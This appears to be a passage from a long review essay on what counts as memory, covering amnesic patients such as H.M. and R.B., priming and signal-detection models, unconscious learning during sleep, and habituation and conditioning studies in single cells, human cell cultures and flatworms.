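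Pluralists can reasonably ask people who adopt a definition to say what it is for and what would show that it fails at this. Klein's definition meets both conditions. It is meant to isolate recollection, and it would be of little use if the difference between remembering and knowing predicted nothing else about people, such as their confidence. A broad definition meets them when researchers use it as Colaço suggests. Finley hopes that his broad definition will reveal parallels between different forms of memory, but he adds that an expanded perspective "may be its own reward", and no experiment could count against that.

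Given these conditions, pluralism about the biology may be temporary. If findings about snails and cells kept carrying over to people in important respects, scientists would have good reason to say that the broad definition identifies a natural kind. If the findings never carried over, scientists would have reason to stop using the definition for that purpose. Either way, the court would need its own definition, because a jury has to decide whether the witness saw the accident, and knowing that her nerve cells work like a snail's would not help it do so.

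## Human memory without awareness: what the experiments show

People can lack awareness at different points between learning something and using it. An amnesic patient may consciously look at a picture and later identify it faster without knowing that she has seen it before. A sleeper may not notice the words an experimenter plays to her. A man may recall a scene from his past in detail without feeling that he was there. Researchers have reported all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

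### H.M. and the star in the mirror

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., then 27, to treat his epilepsy. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his condition over the next 14 years. In 1962 his IQ was 118, well above the average of 100, but his score on the corresponding memory scale was 64. In 1966 his father took him to see his mother in hospital three times within a week. A few hours after the third visit, H.M. seemed to remember none of them, although he had a vague idea that something might have happened to his mother. He felt uneasy about his parents on the journey to Boston that followed, but the unease had gone by the next day.

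Brenda Milner had given H.M. his best-known task some years earlier. He traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror, so he had to move in the opposite direction from the one he saw. He did 30 trials over three days, according to the online textbook from Atlantic OER. His errors and times fell within each day and from one day to the next, though he never recalled having done the task before. Milner reported no results from healthy people, so her experiment could not show whether he learned as fast as they would have. Macmillan's textbook figure *Implicit memory without explicit memory* plots a later study in which H.M. did seven trials a session on three successive days, then returned after a week, after 15 days and after nearly a year. He still had the skill at the last session.

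H.M.'s performance on the tracing task was not purely unconscious. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that experimenters explained the task to him in words every time, and that he could use their instructions while he was tracing. But he heard the instructions on the first day as well as the last, so they do not explain why he improved.

It is less clear what improved. People who miss a target automatically correct their next movements without noticing. In a mirror this correction goes the wrong way. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* describes evidence that the automatic process still works against people in mirror tasks after a few days of practice, which makes H.M.'s success puzzling. He may have learned a new way of controlling his hand instead of adjusting the old one.

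H.M. remembered the task on the broad view, because practice changed how he performed it for most of a year, but not on the narrow view, because he never relived a session. The star-tracing task is a poor test of the intermediate view, because its supporters first have to decide whether a skill stores content.

H.M.'s knowledge of his house is a better example of stored content. In 1958, five years after the operation, he and his parents moved to a bungalow. Eight years later he could draw an accurate floor plan of it, and he could still do so in 1977, three years after moving out. This knowledge meets both of the usual tests for stored content, because a floor plan can be wrong and H.M. could use what he knew of the rooms for a task he had never practised. Yet he could not describe the workplace where he had spent his weekdays for six months. He was conscious of the layout as he drew it,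 but he had learned it after losing most of his ability to recollect events. It is factual knowledge, which counts as memory on the intermediate view but not on the narrow one.

### Priming in amnesic patients and in healthy people

In 1968 the British psychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz showed amnesic patients a very incomplete drawing or word, then fuller and fuller versions until they could name it. When the patients went through the same series again, including on later days, they could name the items from less complete versions. The result resembles Schneider's from 1912, but it led to much more research.

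Berry, Kessels and colleagues, in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, list this study among many in which amnesic patients improved less than healthy people. H.M. also improved on a test with incomplete pictures, but he still did worse than the comparison group.

In 1970 Warrington and Weiskrantz compared several ways of testing people on a list of words they had read. Amnesic patients did much worse than other people at recalling or recognising the words, but about as well at identifying them from fragments or first letters. In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler showed that the instructions affect the result. They gave people the first three letters of words. When they asked for a word from the list, healthy people did better than amnesic patients. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, which did not prompt an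 attempt to remember, the patients produced as many listed words as the healthy people did.

In 1982, Tulving, Schacter and Heather Stark found a similar separation in people without brain damage. Their volunteers studied a list of 96 words. An hour later and again a week later, they tried to recognise the studied words and to complete words with missing letters, such as A_ _A_ _IN for "assassin". After a week they were much worse at recognising the words than after an hour, but having studied a word helped them complete its fragment just as much.

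Participants were also equally likely to complete the fragment of a studied word whether or not they had recognised the word. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone recognises 60 of 100 studied words and completes the fragments of 50. If recognition and completion are independent, she should complete about 30 of the 60 recognised words and 20 of the 40 unrecognised ones, which is half of each group. If reading a word earlier helped her only when she recognised it, she should complete a larger share of the 60 than of the 40.

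The broad view counts priming as memory and the narrow view does not. The intermediate view is harder to apply, because a person who reads "assassin" in an experiment already had the word stored, and reading it again may only make it easier to find. A later test of H.M. supports this explanation for some kinds of priming. He completed three-letter stems with words he had just read as often as healthy people did, provided the words were in the dictionary before his operation. He did not show normal priming for words that entered the dictionary after 1965, which he had never learned. But when the experimenters flashed words very briefly on a screen, earlier reading helped him identify both the new words and the old ones. So priming sometimes depends on a word a person already has stored, and sometimes on a change in how they see a pattern of letters.

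### One memory signal or two?

These results persuaded many psychologists that amnesia damages a conscious memory system but spares one or more unconscious ones. In *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency*, Berry, Shanks and colleagues (2012) compared this idea with a simpler one, in which a single memory signal drives both recognition and priming. They used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence.

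In the single-system model, each item in a test has a memory strength *f*, which is higher on average for items the person has studied. To decide whether she has seen an item before, she uses

J = f + e₁,

where e₁ is random noise, and she answers "old" if J exceeds a threshold C. The same strength also affects how soon she identifies the item as an incomplete picture gradually becomes clearer:

L = b − sf + e₂.

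Here L is the step at which she identifies the item, b and s are constants, and e₂ is separate noise. A stronger item has a lower L, meaning she needs to see less of it. The rival models give recognition and priming separate strengths, which are unrelated in one model and may be correlated to any degree in the other.

Berry and colleagues tested these models on 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and 24 healthy people of similar age and estimated intelligence. Participants judged whether each of 40 pictured objects was larger than a shoebox. A few minutes later, they saw those objects mixed with 40 new ones. Each picture began as a few small squares, and each key press made it more complete, in up to ten steps. Participants named the object as soon as they could, then said whether it had appeared in the first part.

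The patients scored 1.00 on recognition and the healthy group scored 2.64, measured as d′, which is 0 for pure guessing. The patients identified studied objects 0.35 of a step earlier than new ones, and the healthy group 0.68 of a step earlier. So the patients showed priming, but less than the healthy group, as the single-system model predicts.

This difference in priming was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction (p = 0.036). The difference was no longer significant when the analysis left out people who had never given one of the four possible kinds of recognition response (p = 0.07). Berry and colleagues accept that the claim of a priming deficit needs a little caution.

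The model could also explain why earlier studies often found normal priming in amnesia. If identifying a picture is subject to more noise than recognising it, the same loss of strength will have a much larger effect on recognition than on priming. The difference between the groups was 2.69 standard deviations for recognition and 0.53 for priming, and the fitted model gave 2.27 and 0.51. A small study could easily miss the difference in priming. *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* makes the same criticism of research on older people, whose priming seems normal in many studies, probably because the tests are unreliable and the samples too small.

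A single memory signal can produce priming even for things people fail to recognise. Suppose that a patient's studied pictures are on average one unit stronger than new ones, and that she judges each picture by J, its strength plus noise. J has a standard deviation of one unit, with strength and noise contributing equally to its variance. If she calls a picture old whenever J exceeds 1, she will recognise half the studied pictures and wrongly accept 16 per cent of the new ones. Among the pictures she calls new, the studied ones are still about 0.75 units stronger on average, because noise pushed some fairly strong pictures below the threshold. She will therefore show about three-quarters of her usual priming for pictures she denies having seen. On the broad view, this is memory without recognition, although the model has no separate unconscious store.

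The patients' actual results gave less support to either side. Among the 15 patients with enough responses to analyse, priming for studied pictures that they judged new was close to zero, whereas healthy people did show such priming. The patients also identified pictures earlier when they judged them old than when they judged them new, whether or not they were right. This link between recognition and priming for individual items fits the model with one signal and contradicts the model with two unrelated signals. The model with two related signals can also produce the link, but it fitted the patients' combined data best when the two signals were identical, so there is little reason to include both.

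Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different tasks. Amnesic patients can sort patterns into categories almost normally while failing to recognise the patterns. *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* reports that a model with a single store of examples can explain this if amnesia makes memory less sensitive, and that healthy people tested after various delays showed closely matching results. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* reports the same difference between the two tasks in healthy people who had less time to study.

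The hardest case for the single-system model is E.P., a patient with severe damage to his medial temporal lobes. His priming was normal, but he could not recognise anything he had studied. If recognition is at chance because studied items have no more strength than new ones, the model predicts no priming. Berry and colleagues admit that patients like E.P. are a particular challenge. Three of their own patients recognised pictures at or near chance but identified studied pictures 0.59 of a step earlier than new ones, which was within the normal range. The model with separate signals fitted two of the three best, though by small margins. Three patients are too few to decide the matter, but E.P.'s case is stronger evidence because researchers tested him repeatedly.

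The dispute is about how many signals there are, so neither outcome would show that people are aware of everything they have learned. Even if a single signal drives both tests, an amnesic patient still names a picture faster because she has seen it before, though she denies having seen it. Someone who defines remembering as conscious recall can refuse to call this memory, but has to accept that seeing the picture changed her behaviour.

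### Learning from words that nobody noticed

In the experiments described so far, people saw the material consciously when they studied it. Katharina Henke's group in Bern has asked whether people can also form new links between things they never consciously perceived. Many psychologists assume that forming such links quickly, as when learning who came to a party with whom, requires consciousness as well as the hippocampus, a structure in the medial temporal lobe. Henke thinks it requires only the hippocampus.

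In 2014 Duss, Henke and colleagues tested unconscious learning in 11 amnesic patients and 11 healthy people. They flashed words too briefly for anyone to see them consciously. In some trials people had to encode single words, and in others a new relation between two words. The patients did as well as the healthy people with single words, but as a group they failed with relations, while the healthy people succeeded. Three patients who had some hippocampal tissue left performed normally on relations too. If the findings are right, people can also learn relations unconsciously, and amnesia usually impairs this ability.

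Henke's group has also tried to teach people vocabulary during sleep. Marc Züst and colleagues (2019) played pairs of an invented word and a real one, such as "tofer" and "key", to 41 people in slow-wave sleep during a nap. After waking, they guessed whether a "tofer" was larger or smaller than a shoebox. They did better than chance when the second word of the pair had repeatedly coincided with a peak in the sleeping brain's slow electrical waves. In 2024 Flavio Schmidig, Simon Ruch and Henke used a computer to time each pair to a peak or a trough, with 15 people in each condition. This time, pairs timed to troughs affected people's guesses 36 hours after sleep, but not 12 hours after.

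The two sleep studies agree that learning is possible, but differ on when. This may be because the 2024 study played the two words at the same time, so when a pair began in a trough, the brain would have processed it during the next peak. But an effect found in one condition, at one delay, in a group of 15 needs independent replication with the timing fixed in advance.

If the effect is real, it is the best evidence that people can store content unconsciously. To answer the question about the shoebox, a volunteer has to connect "tofer" with a fact about keys that the recording never mentioned. This is more than a stronger response to a familiar sound, so it would count as memory on the intermediate view. It would not count on the narrow view, because the sleeper presumably has no experience of hearing the words to relive later.

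Critics doubt whether participants in studies of unconscious learning are unaware. Experimenters usually give an awareness test and conclude that people were unaware if the group does not score significantly above chance. A small group can easily fall short of significance even if some of its members were aware. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks examined this problem in 2016 for contextual cuing, in which people find a target faster when its surroundings repeat, supposedly without noticing the repetition. Across 73 studies, most awareness tests had not found scores significantly above chance. When Vadillo and colleagues combined the results, participants scored about 0.31 of a standard deviation above chance.

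A study with 16 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 84 people. A non-significant awareness test in a study of 16 people is therefore weak evidence that they were unaware.

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by analysing only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Shanks has shown that this can also mislead, because some aware people score badly through inattention or bad luck and end up in the supposedly unaware group.

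Lina Skora and colleagues encountered this difficulty in 2023 when they repeated a well-known 2008 experiment in which people learned from rewards which of several hidden symbols to respond to. They found learning with the original method, but a separate check could not establish that all the participants had been unaware of the symbols. When they set the symbols' visibility for each person and checked awareness on every trial, they found evidence that no unconscious learning took place. The experiment concerned rewards, not relations between words, so it does not refute Henke's results. But it shows that apparent unconscious learning can disappear when the awareness test improves.

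Sleep studies have an advantage because experimenters can use brain recordings to check that a person is in deep sleep, and words played to a sleeper are much less likely to reach awareness than a picture on a screen. But the evidence that people can unconsciously learn new relations between things comes from fewer and smaller studies than the evidence that amnesic patients show priming.

### R.B.'s unowned scenes

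R.B. could describe his past but did not feel that it was his, which makes him the reverse of an amnesic patient. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) reports that a car hit him in 2002 while he was cycling. He was a 43-year-old engineer with a master's degree in physics. He had head injuries and some mild problems, including loss of memory of the several days around the accident. He was no longer taking painkillers by the time of the memory tests.

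About two months after leaving hospital, he said he did not "own" any memories from before the accident. He could picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and could relive being there, but it felt as though someone else had described it to him. He recalled a family outing to the beach as if he were "looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". Other people confirmed the events wherever Klein and Nichols could check them. His memories of events after the accident felt like his own, as memories normally do.

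Klein and Nichols conclude that one mental process supplies the content of a recollection and another supplies the sense that it is one's own. Klein takes the case as support for the idea that the feeling of pastness arises at retrieval. R.B. retrieved the content without that feeling, so by Klein's definition he had no memory of the lounge.

Michaelian objects that this classification puts the boundary in the wrong place. He imagines three people:

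- The first retrieves a scene from her past and feels that she is reliving it.
- The second, like R.B., retrieves a scene from his past without that feeling.
- The third pictures a scene that she never experienced.

The narrow view counts only retrieval with the feeling as remembering, so it groups retrieval without the feeling with picturing an invented scene. The intermediate view counts both kinds of retrieval as remembering. Michaelian prefers this because the two have more in common with each other than either has with picturing an invented scene. He also suggests that R.B. used the word "remembering" to distinguish scenes retrieved without the feeling from imagined ones.

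Michaelian's argument is persuasive about where the scenes came from, but less so about R.B.'s choice of words. R.B. said in one interview that he was remembering "scenes, not facts", but Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, quotes him as saying that his memories felt like facts he knew, such as who the first president was. Someone describing such an unusual experience may well contradict himself. Other people's confirmation is better evidence than either remark.

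Klein describes another patient, J.V., who lost his recollections to brain disease and then relearned the details of his life as facts from other people. Like R.B., J.V. lacked the feeling of reliving his past. Both men remember something on the intermediate view, but only R.B. was retrieving what he had kept from the events themselves.

Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, questions whether ownership was the only thing missing. When R.B. said that a scene was "not my memory", he may have meant that it was not *his* memory or that it did not feel like a memory at all. His frequent comparisons with imagining support the second reading. Roache also argues that people could not all lack the feeling of remembering all the time. Remembering normally lets people know what happened without having to work it out, which requires them to be able to distinguish remembering from imagining.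 R.B. had to work it out by noticing that the scenes fitted what he knew of his life.

Klein replies that Roache would have to explain how so many imaginings turned into R.B.'s entire stock of recollections within months. This partly misses the point, because Roache accepts that the scenes were memories and denies only that they felt like memories. But Klein also quotes R.B. comparing the scenes to a film about himself that he had not made. Someone watching such a film would know that it showed real events but would not feel that he had been there, which fits Klein's account better than Roache's. The disagreement is hard to settle with one patient, whose reports are the only evidence of what he felt.

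The case is also hard to reconcile with the idea that recollection is just a strong memory signal. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* explains that some single-system theorists treat "remember" and "know" answers as points on one scale, with a higher threshold for "remember". If so, a vivid and detailed scene should normally exceed the higher threshold. R.B.'s scenes were vivid, he could call them up at will, and he did not doubt that the events had happened, yet the feeling was missing. A single scale would need some addition to explain this.

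Over the following months R.B. came to feel that his memories were his own, one at a time and in no order he could discern. After about eight months he felt this about all of them, including the one of the lounge. He had been able to describe that scene all along, so the content had survived the accident and only the feeling of ownership had to return. A supporter of the narrow view can say that R.B. had no memory of the lounge in the second month and had one by the eighth, but under any definition he was drawing in both months on what he had kept from being there.

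## Learning in single cells and other organisms without brains

An amnesic patient who cannot recollect an event still has neurons in which its effects can persist, but *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long, is a single cell and has none. It anchors itself to a surface and draws in particles of food. When jolted, it contracts into a ball and cannot feed until it has stretched out again, so a Stentor that contracted at every harmless ripple would eat very little. After repeated mild jolts it stops contracting. This decline in response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation, and it also occurs in people, for example when someone moves into a house by a railway and after a few weeks no longer wakes for the trains.

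On the broad view, a habituated Stentor remembers the jolts. One can test whether this memory has anything else in common with ours by following Colaço and looking in Stentor for features of human memory that the definition does not guarantee.

### Ruling out fatigue

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported in 1906 that a related species, *Stentor roeselii*, changed its behaviour with experience. When he squirted an irritating dye at a cell, it first bent away, then drove water at the source with its hair-like cilia, and finally contracted. When it stretched out again half a minute later and met more dye, it contracted at once. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025), a 1960s attempt to reproduce this failed, but that attempt used *S. coeruleus*. Jeremy Gunawardena's group succeeded with the right species in 2019. However, half a minute is short enough that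 immediate after-effects of the dye might explain the change.

Habituation to taps lasts much longer. David Wood studied it in *S. coeruleus* in 1969 and found that the decline in contractions depended on how many taps a cell had received, not on how often it had contracted. This is evidence against fatigue, which should depend on the contractions. A Stentor that has stopped contracting at mild taps will also contract at a harder one, so it is not too exhausted to contract.

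These results are consistent with the touch sensor becoming less sensitive, which is probably what happens. Wood later traced habituation to changes in the channels through which the cell detects touch. The cells recover within hours, which is evidence against permanent damage but does not rule out temporary strain.

Slime moulds provide a better test of whether habituation is specific to a stimulus. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reviews experiments in which the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant cell with many nuclei, had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days it avoided the quinine less and less. But slime moulds that had got used to either quinine or caffeine still avoided the other. Fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity would have weakened their reactions to both.

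### Faster relearning

Wood also found that taps can still affect a Stentor after it seems to have forgotten them. After a rest, the cells contracted about as readily as they had at first, but they stopped contracting sooner during a second series of taps. Similarly, Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who published the first experiments on human forgetting in 1885, found that when he could no longer recite a list of nonsense syllables, he could relearn it faster than he had first learned it.

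Rajan and Marshall reproduced Wood's result in 2025, but it has a simpler explanation. If a cell's chance of contracting starts at 90 per cent, falls during the first series and recovers only to 70 per cent during the rest period, the second series starts at 70 per cent. The cell then reaches any low level sooner, even though all it has kept is some of its original habituation.

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, from Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard, tested this. The researchers tapped dishes of cells from below 60 times, let the cells rest, then tapped the dishes 60 more times. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart and the rests lasted one, two, three or five hours, with 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell took about 11 taps to fall to half its initial response in the first series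 and 36 per cent fewer in the second. But its response had recovered to only about 70 per cent of its initial level after the rest, so incomplete recovery could explain the faster decline.

The researchers therefore compared the speed of learning at the same level of response. Suppose the cell stored only one quantity, which determined its chance of contracting, and each tap changed that quantity by an amount that depended only on its current value. If a tap lowered the chance of contracting from 50 to 40 per cent in the first series, it would do the same whenever the chance reached 50 per cent in the second. In all 12 combinations, however, the relation between the response and its rate of decline differed between the two series. A cell must therefore store something else that changes how quickly it habituates. One of the paper's referees, who had suspected that faster relearning was only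 incomplete recovery, wrote that the data were clearly inconsistent with that idea.

Some cells took longer to habituate the second time, and the average advantage shrank as the rest period got longer. But the experiment shows that one cell can keep a trace that is not visible in its ordinary response, just as *Aplysia* keeps its memory for sensitization after the reflex has returned to normal.

The same experiment also found something like the spacing effect, in which people remember more when they spread out their study. Cells needed roughly the same number of taps, between 11 and 13, for their response to fall by half, whether the taps came one, two or three minutes apart. But the effect was more lasting when the taps were further apart. An hour later, the cells' initial response had recovered to 70 per cent of its original level after the one-minute series, 47 per cent after the two-minute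 series and 33 per cent after the three-minute series.

### New proteins and forgetting

Animals generally need to make new proteins to form memories that last a day or more, as sea snails do for long-term sensitization. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, tested whether the same is true of Stentor. They gave cells cycloheximide or puromycin, two drugs that impair protein production. The treated cells habituated faster than usual and stayed habituated for longer. Because both drugs had this effect, it is less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

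Rajan and colleagues conclude that Stentor stores the memory by altering existing proteins and needs new ones to forget. For example, a cell might recover its sensitivity by replacing altered touch receptors with new ones. This reverses the usual expectation, described by senior researcher Wallace Marshall in UCSF's account of the work (2026), that forming a memory means making a molecule and forgetting means losing it.

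Stentor is less of an exception than this suggests, because its habituation lasts for hours, not weeks, and short-term memory in animals doesn't usually require new proteins either. More surprisingly, the drugs improved Stentor's retention, whereas such drugs impair long-term memory in animals.

Other results match findings on learning in animals. Extra calcium in the water improved habituation, while a drug called KN-93 made it slower and weaker. KN-93 inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. Neurons use CaMKII to change the sensitivity of the receptors on their surface. Marshall suggests that brain cells may have inherited this mechanism from earlier cells that could learn on their own.

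That is plausible, but the KN-93 result does not prove it, because the drug also blocks some calcium channels. CaMKII also has other jobs in the body, including in heart muscle, so finding it in two organisms does not show that it does the same thing in both. A shared enzyme is better evidence of a shared mechanism if it acts on similar targets in both organisms, but Rajan and colleagues have not yet identified which change to the receptors stores Stentor's memory.

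They also found that when a habituated Stentor divides, its daughter cells can remain habituated. This makes sense if altered receptors are spread over the surface, since each daughter would receive some of them. Human children do not inherit their parents' recollections. This inheritance is also a problem for Martin and Deutscher's rule that one can remember only what one has experienced. Either the daughter counts as having undergone the taps its parent received, or its altered response is a memory of something that did not happen to it.

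### Can a single cell associate two events?

Habituation needs only one kind of stimulus, whereas associative learning, such as conditioning, links two. The main difficulty in testing for associative learning is that shocks can make an organism more responsive to everything, so experimenters give a control group the same stimuli at unrelated times.

Sea anemones have nerve cells but no brain. Before training, 19 per cent of the anemones in one experiment retracted at a light. Ten minutes after experimenters had paired the light with a shock, 72 per cent did, compared with 30 per cent of those that had received the light and the shock separately. The evidence for association is therefore the difference between 72 and 30 per cent rather than the whole rise from 19 per cent.

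The psychologist Beatrice Gelber claimed in the 1950s that *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, could learn by association. Offord, in *Infographic*, describes how Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with edible bacteria into the cells' water, after which the cells also approached a bare wire. Critics suggested that bacteria left in the water had attracted the cells, and some could not reproduce the result. Gershman told The Scientist that the critics' experiments had problems and that Gelber had run several careful controls. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, which he co-wrote, argues that biologists dismissed Gelber's findings partly because they assumed that single cells could not learn in this way. Even if they did, that does not show that Gelber was right.

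Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the problem of leftover food. They exposed single cells to a vibration and then to an electric shock, which made the cells jerk backwards. The cells increasingly jerked at the vibration, before the shock. Control cells that received the two stimuli separately showed no sustained increase, so a general rise in responsiveness does not explain the result.

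Gershman's laboratory reported in a 2026 preprint that Stentor can also learn by association. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, a few dozen cells received a weak tap, which normally made only a modest proportion of them contract, and a strong tap one second later. The pair came every 45 seconds, the time a Stentor needs to stretch out again. Over the first ten pairs, a growing number of cells contracted at the weak tap, but after that the number fell.

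This pattern alone could be sensitization followed by habituation. A strong tap might make a cell more responsive to any tap for a while, until it got used to strong taps too. The rise would show an association only if it were larger than in cells that received equally many weak and strong taps at unrelated times. Gershman calls the earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms controversial, so the Stentor result needs the same comparison that Hennessey and colleagues made.

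An association would also matter for the intermediate view. If a Stentor contracted at a weak tap because a strong one usually followed, its response could in a sense be mistaken when no strong tap came. There is less reason to call a habituated response mistaken. But one contraction in one situation would be poor evidence that the cell could flexibly use what it had stored, so the experiment would not settle whether the trace had content.

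### Human cells in a dish

Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, asked whether the spacing effect could arise without a nervous system. They grew human kidney cells and cells from a neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve tissue. The kidney cells are the clearer test because the cancer cells have some connection with the nervous system.

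In *Aplysia* neurons, serotonin starts a chain of signals inside the cell that leads to lasting memory. The experimenters replaced serotonin with two drugs, forskolin and TPA, which activate two of the enzymes that serotonin activates. In neurons, these enzymes help switch on CREB, a protein that turns on genes needed for long-term memory. The experimenters had added a gene to their cells that was controlled by CREB and produced luciferase, an enzyme that makes light. They chose a version of luciferase that the cell quickly destroys, so a high level a day later meant that the gene was still active.

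After 24 hours, luciferase was 29 per cent above the level in untreated cells if the cells had received one three-minute pulse of TPA, and 391 per cent above it if they had received four pulses ten minutes apart. When the experimenters gave both drugs together, luciferase after four hours was 1.4 times as high with four pulses as with one. After 24 hours it was 2.8 times as high, so repetition mainly slowed the decline.

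Four pulses also deliver more of the drug than one, so the researchers tested the effect of spacing by comparing them with a single 12-minute pulse that gave the same total exposure. A day later, the single pulse had produced less luciferase than the four separate pulses. For TPA, a ten-minute gap worked better than gaps of 20 or 30 minutes. Drugs that inhibited CREB or ERK, an enzyme that helps activate CREB, removed the advantage of spacing. The researchers had earlier found that two events 45 minutes apart sensitized the snail *Aplysia* as well as four events did, but two pulses did not produce a lasting response in the human cells.

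### Is the glow a memory?

Kukushkin and colleagues call luciferase a "proxy" for memory. In Quanta Magazine, Kukushkin goes further and argues that behaviour began as a convenient way to measure memory and came to define it. Neurons removed from a sensitized snail and kept alive cannot withdraw a siphon, but he thinks it arbitrary to say that the memory has gone. Gershman uses the word "memory" even more widely and counts a footprint as one.

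Kukushkin is right about the neurons. They keep a change that would have lengthened the reflex, and a touch would reveal it if they were still connected to the muscle. With the glowing cells, however, the experimenters measured how long the response to the pulses lasted, not whether the pulses changed the response to something later. By Semon's distinction, the glow might be a slow after-effect that has not yet died away. A test of memory on the broad view would let the cells return to their resting level, then give trained and untrained cells another pulse and compare their responses. The researchers did find altered amounts of CREB in the cells after a day, and propose to investigate whether this affects later training.

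The glow is also of no use to the cell, since the experimenters added the luciferase gene. It indicates that CREB is active, and in a neuron some of the genes that CREB switches on change how the cell works. "Proxy" is therefore the right word for the glow. The experiment is good evidence about the processes that precede a memory, but weaker evidence that a kidney cell has one.

A spacing effect alone is also weak evidence that a process is related to human memory. Dry soil in a pot ends up wetter if a gardener adds four cups of water at intervals than if all four go in at once, because much of the single dose runs out of the bottom, but nobody would conclude that soil learns. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an article about the kidney-cell experiment, nevertheless claims a "deep continuity of learning" across all cell types. Two cell lines cannot establish that. Kukushkin suggests that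 sceptics should have to prove a difference, but this would require them to refute a claim that few laboratories have tested.

The shared molecules strengthen the comparison. In fruit flies, changing the amount of a protein called SHP2 in certain neurons alters both the best interval between training sessions and the timing of ERK activity. In the human cells, blocking ERK removes the advantage of spacing. Researchers could therefore use cells in a dish to identify drugs that might change the best training interval in an animal, then test those drugs in animals.

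### How little machinery is needed

In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) designed genetic circuits for the bacterium *E. coli* that would habituate, become sensitized or respond more to spaced than to massed signals. They simulated the circuits but did not build them. In the habituation circuit, a chemical signal switches on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, which is the response. The other makes a repressor, a protein that blocks the first gene and breaks down slowly.

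In a simplified version with invented figures, each signal adds one unit of repressor, a tenth of the repressor disappears before the next signal, and the response is proportional to 1/(1 + I²), where I is the amount of repressor left when a signal arrives. At the first signal I is 0 and the response is at its maximum. At the second I is 0.9 and the response is 55 per cent of the maximum. The response falls to 25 per cent at the third signal and 14 per cent at the fourth. During a long pause the repressor disappears and the response recovers. If the pauses between signals are too long, the repressor never accumulates and the circuit does not habituate.

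The fact that a two-gene circuit can habituate makes it easier to believe that real cells do, because they have far more genes available. It also means that Stentor and people could have acquired habituation separately, so findings about one might not apply to the other. Unlike this circuit, though, Stentor habituates faster to a second series of signals. The circuit cannot do this because it keeps no trace of the first series once the repressor has gone. A cell that relearns faster needs at least one more lasting change.

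### Flatworms and transferred memories

The boldest claims about memory without a brain came from experiments on planarian flatworms, which have small brains of about 10,000 neurons but can regrow a lost head. In 1955 James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that worms learned to contract at a light that came before a shock. Researchers later reported that worms kept this learning after losing and regrowing their heads, and that untrained worms could acquire it by eating trained ones or receiving their RNA. If these reports were right, memories would be chemicals that one animal could pass to another.

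Some laboratories, including that of the Nobel laureate Melvin Calvin, could not train the worms. A later review counted 36 successful uses of the light-and-shock method and seven published failures. By the end of the 1970s, most psychologists studying planarians, including McConnell, had moved to other subjects.

Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated the 1960s version with the strictest controls. Twelve worms received five blocks of 25 trials in which a shock ended three seconds of light. Another 12 received the lights and shocks separately. Contractions at the light had risen by about 1.4 per block in the original work, but did not rise in the new experiment (−0.02 per block). The paired and separate groups did not differ significantly. A more recent training method and two versions that used ultraviolet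 light also failed, as did tests on a second species and on worms from a river where McConnell probably collected his.

Kelso and colleagues also found that observers scored the worms unreliably. Two observers agreed on 92 per cent of trials, but mainly because both had seen nothing. When at least one of them reported a contraction, they agreed only 22 per cent of the time. The older experiments all relied on this kind of judgement, and an observer who expects trained worms to contract may see more contractions. Kelso and colleagues do not conclude that flatworms cannot learn, and they did not repeat the older maze experiments. But if the worms had not learned to link the light with the shock, they had no memory of that link to pass on.

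In 2013 Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin tested flatworms using automatic tracking and no shocks. Worms that had spent ten days feeding in rough-floored dishes were quicker to feed in such a dish than worms from smooth ones. The experimenters then cut off the worms' heads. Once new heads had grown, a brief reminder session restored this advantage. The failure of the light-and-shock method does not weaken this result. But the nerve cords in the rest of the body and the touch receptors in the skin survived the operation. These might have kept an altered sensitivity to rough surfaces, much as Stentor seems to, without the old brain's memory returning to the new one.

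In 2018, Bédécarrats, Glanzman and others revived the idea of memory transfer with an experiment on the snail *Aplysia*. They took RNA from the nervous systems of snails that had received tail shocks and injected it into snails that had not been shocked. A day later, the recipients withdrew their siphons for about 40 seconds after a touch, compared with about five seconds for snails given RNA from unshocked donors. Each group had only seven snails, but the difference was large.

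The experiment transferred sensitization between the snails. Serotonin can produce sensitization in *Aplysia* neurons without any shocks, and nobody thinks a dose of serotonin contains a record of a shock, so a snail could become sensitized without receiving such a record. A better test of memory transfer would be to train two groups of donors to respond to different signals, then check whether each group of recipients responded more to its own donors' signal. Without such a result, the experiment supports a role for RNA in maintaining sensitization, but not the transfer of stored content.

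### Which findings apply to people

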